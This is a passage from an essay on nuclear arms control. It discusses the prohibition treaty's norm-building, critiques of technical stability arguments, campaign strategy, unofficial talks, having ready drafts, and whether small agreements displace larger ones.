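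Supporters reply that the treaty works by changing what people consider acceptable, and that this takes time. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said the treaty had influenced even the boycotting powers. Just before or during the conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims. Parke said both governments knew the conference would discuss victims. The timing fits her claim, but these measures deal with past tests and don't change either country's arsenal.

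Campaigners made a similar argument about the test ban in 1996. They accepted a flawed text mainly because it would help to stigmatise testing (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). No country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so a norm may help even without a treaty in force. But when the main nuclear powers signed the test ban, they had already stopped testing or were about to, and they have not decided to give up their weapons.

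Public shame also affects democracies more than dictatorships. A British or French government has to answer campaigners at home, while Russian and North Korean leaders can ignore or jail them. Over the next decade, supporters could look for evidence that the norm is working, such as an American ally joining the treaty or a nuclear-armed state citing the treaty as a reason to cut its arsenal.

### Why technical arguments do not win support

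Specialists usually defend arms control as a way to increase strategic stability. Nancy Gallagher argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that these technical arguments depend on political beliefs that experts cannot settle with evidence.

In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin assumed that both superpowers wanted above all to avoid all-out war, so they concluded that each should keep a force able to retaliate and avoid threatening the other's retaliatory force. Officials in the Reagan administration thought Soviet leaders were aggressors preparing to fight a nuclear war, so they concluded that the United States needed superior forces. Both groups talked about stability but recommended nearly opposite policies.

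Suppose two senators accept an estimate that a treaty would cut the yearly risk of accidental war from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. Both put the yearly risk of a deliberate attack at 0.1 percent without the treaty. The first expects the treaty to leave that risk unchanged, and so estimates that the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. The second expects the rival to see the treaty as a sign of weakness, which would raise the risk of a deliberate attack to 0.5 percent and the total from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. A better estimate of the risk of accidents would not change either senator's mind, because they disagree about how the rival would respond to the treaty.

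Gallagher adds that opponents can hide political motives behind technical objections that nobody can disprove. She notes that the agreements of the 1970s provoked a backlash in the United States instead of building momentum for deeper cuts. She doubts that avoiding the Senate through voluntary accords can accomplish much, because the political disagreement remains.

Her alternative, which she calls cooperative security, treats arms control as a way to build order between states and gradually reduce their use of threats. She finds an early example in a panel that Oppenheimer chaired for the State Department in the early 1950s. The panel recommended limits that would remove the fear of a "sudden knock-out blow", with no more inspection than the Soviets could tolerate. It also called for talks to understand what Soviet leaders wanted, and a long effort to explain to Americans and their allies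 why nuclear superiority would not keep them safe.

Gallagher explains well why technical arguments have failed, but her remedy would be hard to carry out. Governments that see each other as enemies would have to change their basic assumptions, which takes more political will than a single treaty. She also acknowledges that Schelling and Halperin's approach provided the reasoning behind several useful agreements. A treaty can pass even when its supporters have different reasons for backing it, as Laird and Smith did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so diplomats may not need to settle the larger argument first.

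### Pressure from four directions

In his strategic plan, Rydell tries to build political will directly. He calls for pressure at all four levels where he locates it, from grassroots movements to the United Nations. The plan centres on physically destroying warheads, bombs, and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. All states would join a binding agreement to do this, with openness, verification and safeguards against rebuilding. Rydell wants campaigners to appeal to governments' self-interest as well as their ideals.

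He hopes for a "perfect storm" of pressure from all four directions. If each kind of pressure were strong one year in three, independently of the others, all four would be strong together in only one year in 81. The real odds should be better because they influence one another. A large movement can push a government into a coalition, and a coalition can put a subject before the United Nations. But leaders have also acted when some of the four were missing. In 1991, Bush acted with no mass movement at home and no UN negotiation to prompt him.

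*How to save the world*, a European Leadership Network handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, recommends a broader set of tools: coalition-building, better communication, new institutions, and changes to economic and legal incentives. Changing incentives is the most promising of these when a government already understands the danger. But few campaigners have anything to offer a general or a president, so they usually need help from a legislature or another government.

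### Unofficial talks and ready drafts

People outside government can discuss ideas that officials cannot yet endorse. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met regularly at the Pugwash conferences from 1957. In 1986, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that let American seismologists install instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union had refused such access for decades.

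In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists like these helped to change Soviet policy. They were most effective when a leader was willing to listen, as Gorbachev was. Under earlier leaders, similar contacts were often friendly but didn't change policy.

Unofficial talks continue, but some of the easiest to arrange are between allies. CSIS, a Washington research centre, has helped bring together American, British and French nuclear experts since 2009, most of them former senior officials (CSIS, 2026). Such meetings can help allies agree on a position. Meetings with Russian and Chinese experts would be more useful for arms control, but those experts may fear trouble at home, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they speak for themselves.

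Preparation matters because political openings often close quickly. Suppose openings last a year on average and are equally likely to close at any moment. Negotiators who need two years to prepare a treaty would have about a 14 percent chance (e⁻²) of finishing in time. If they had a draft and needed only six months, the chance would be about 61 percent. In 1963, the negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days partly because they already had a draft.

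According to the Carnegie Council and Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Nuclear Complacency*, some participants in a 2025 workshop said that the arms control community missed chances to offer solutions during the North Korean missile crisis of 2017 and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 because it was not ready. Others noted that the people who built the older treaty system are gone. One suggested choosing a distant goal, such as abolishing nuclear weapons in 80 years, and planning backwards from it.

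A ready draft is cheap insurance, since a few dozen officials cost far less than a missile programme. But it would not have produced a treaty in 2022, when neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to negotiate. Governments can also waste the time they have. Early in the Ukraine war, Ed Ifft, a former American negotiator, warned that the United States and Russia might "fritter away" the three years left before New START expired, and they did.

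### Can small steps do harm?

Some supporters of disarmament worry that modest agreements let leaders look responsible while avoiding cuts. The partial test ban of 1963 is their best example. It removed the fallout that had alarmed the public, the protest movement shrank, and the United States went on to conduct most of its nuclear tests underground.

Hotlines and notifications, however, give little support to the idea that small steps crowd out larger ones. The 1963 hotline agreement came less than two months before the partial test ban, the 1971 agreement came eight months before SALT I, and the 1988 agreement came while the INF Treaty was taking effect. Better relations probably produced both the small steps and the large ones, so the sequence does not prove that the small steps led to the large ones.

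Critics of arms control worry that any new agreement rewards a government that broke the last one. Weaver's list of Russian violations is a good reason to ask how much worse off the United States would be if Russia cheated on each proposal. An unannounced missile launch would be obvious at once and would leave the United States no worse off than if there were no agreement. A hidden increase in warheads during a freeze could matter much more, so a freeze needs a short term, a way to leave and a plan for responding to violations.

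Diplomats can reduce the danger that one step will take the place of others by setting a date for the next one. In their statement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the campaigners welcomed the idea of talks among all five powers but said these talks should not replace direct American talks with Russia and China. They also asked the nuclear-armed states to begin disarmament negotiations by the end of 2026. By early December, those negotiations had not started.
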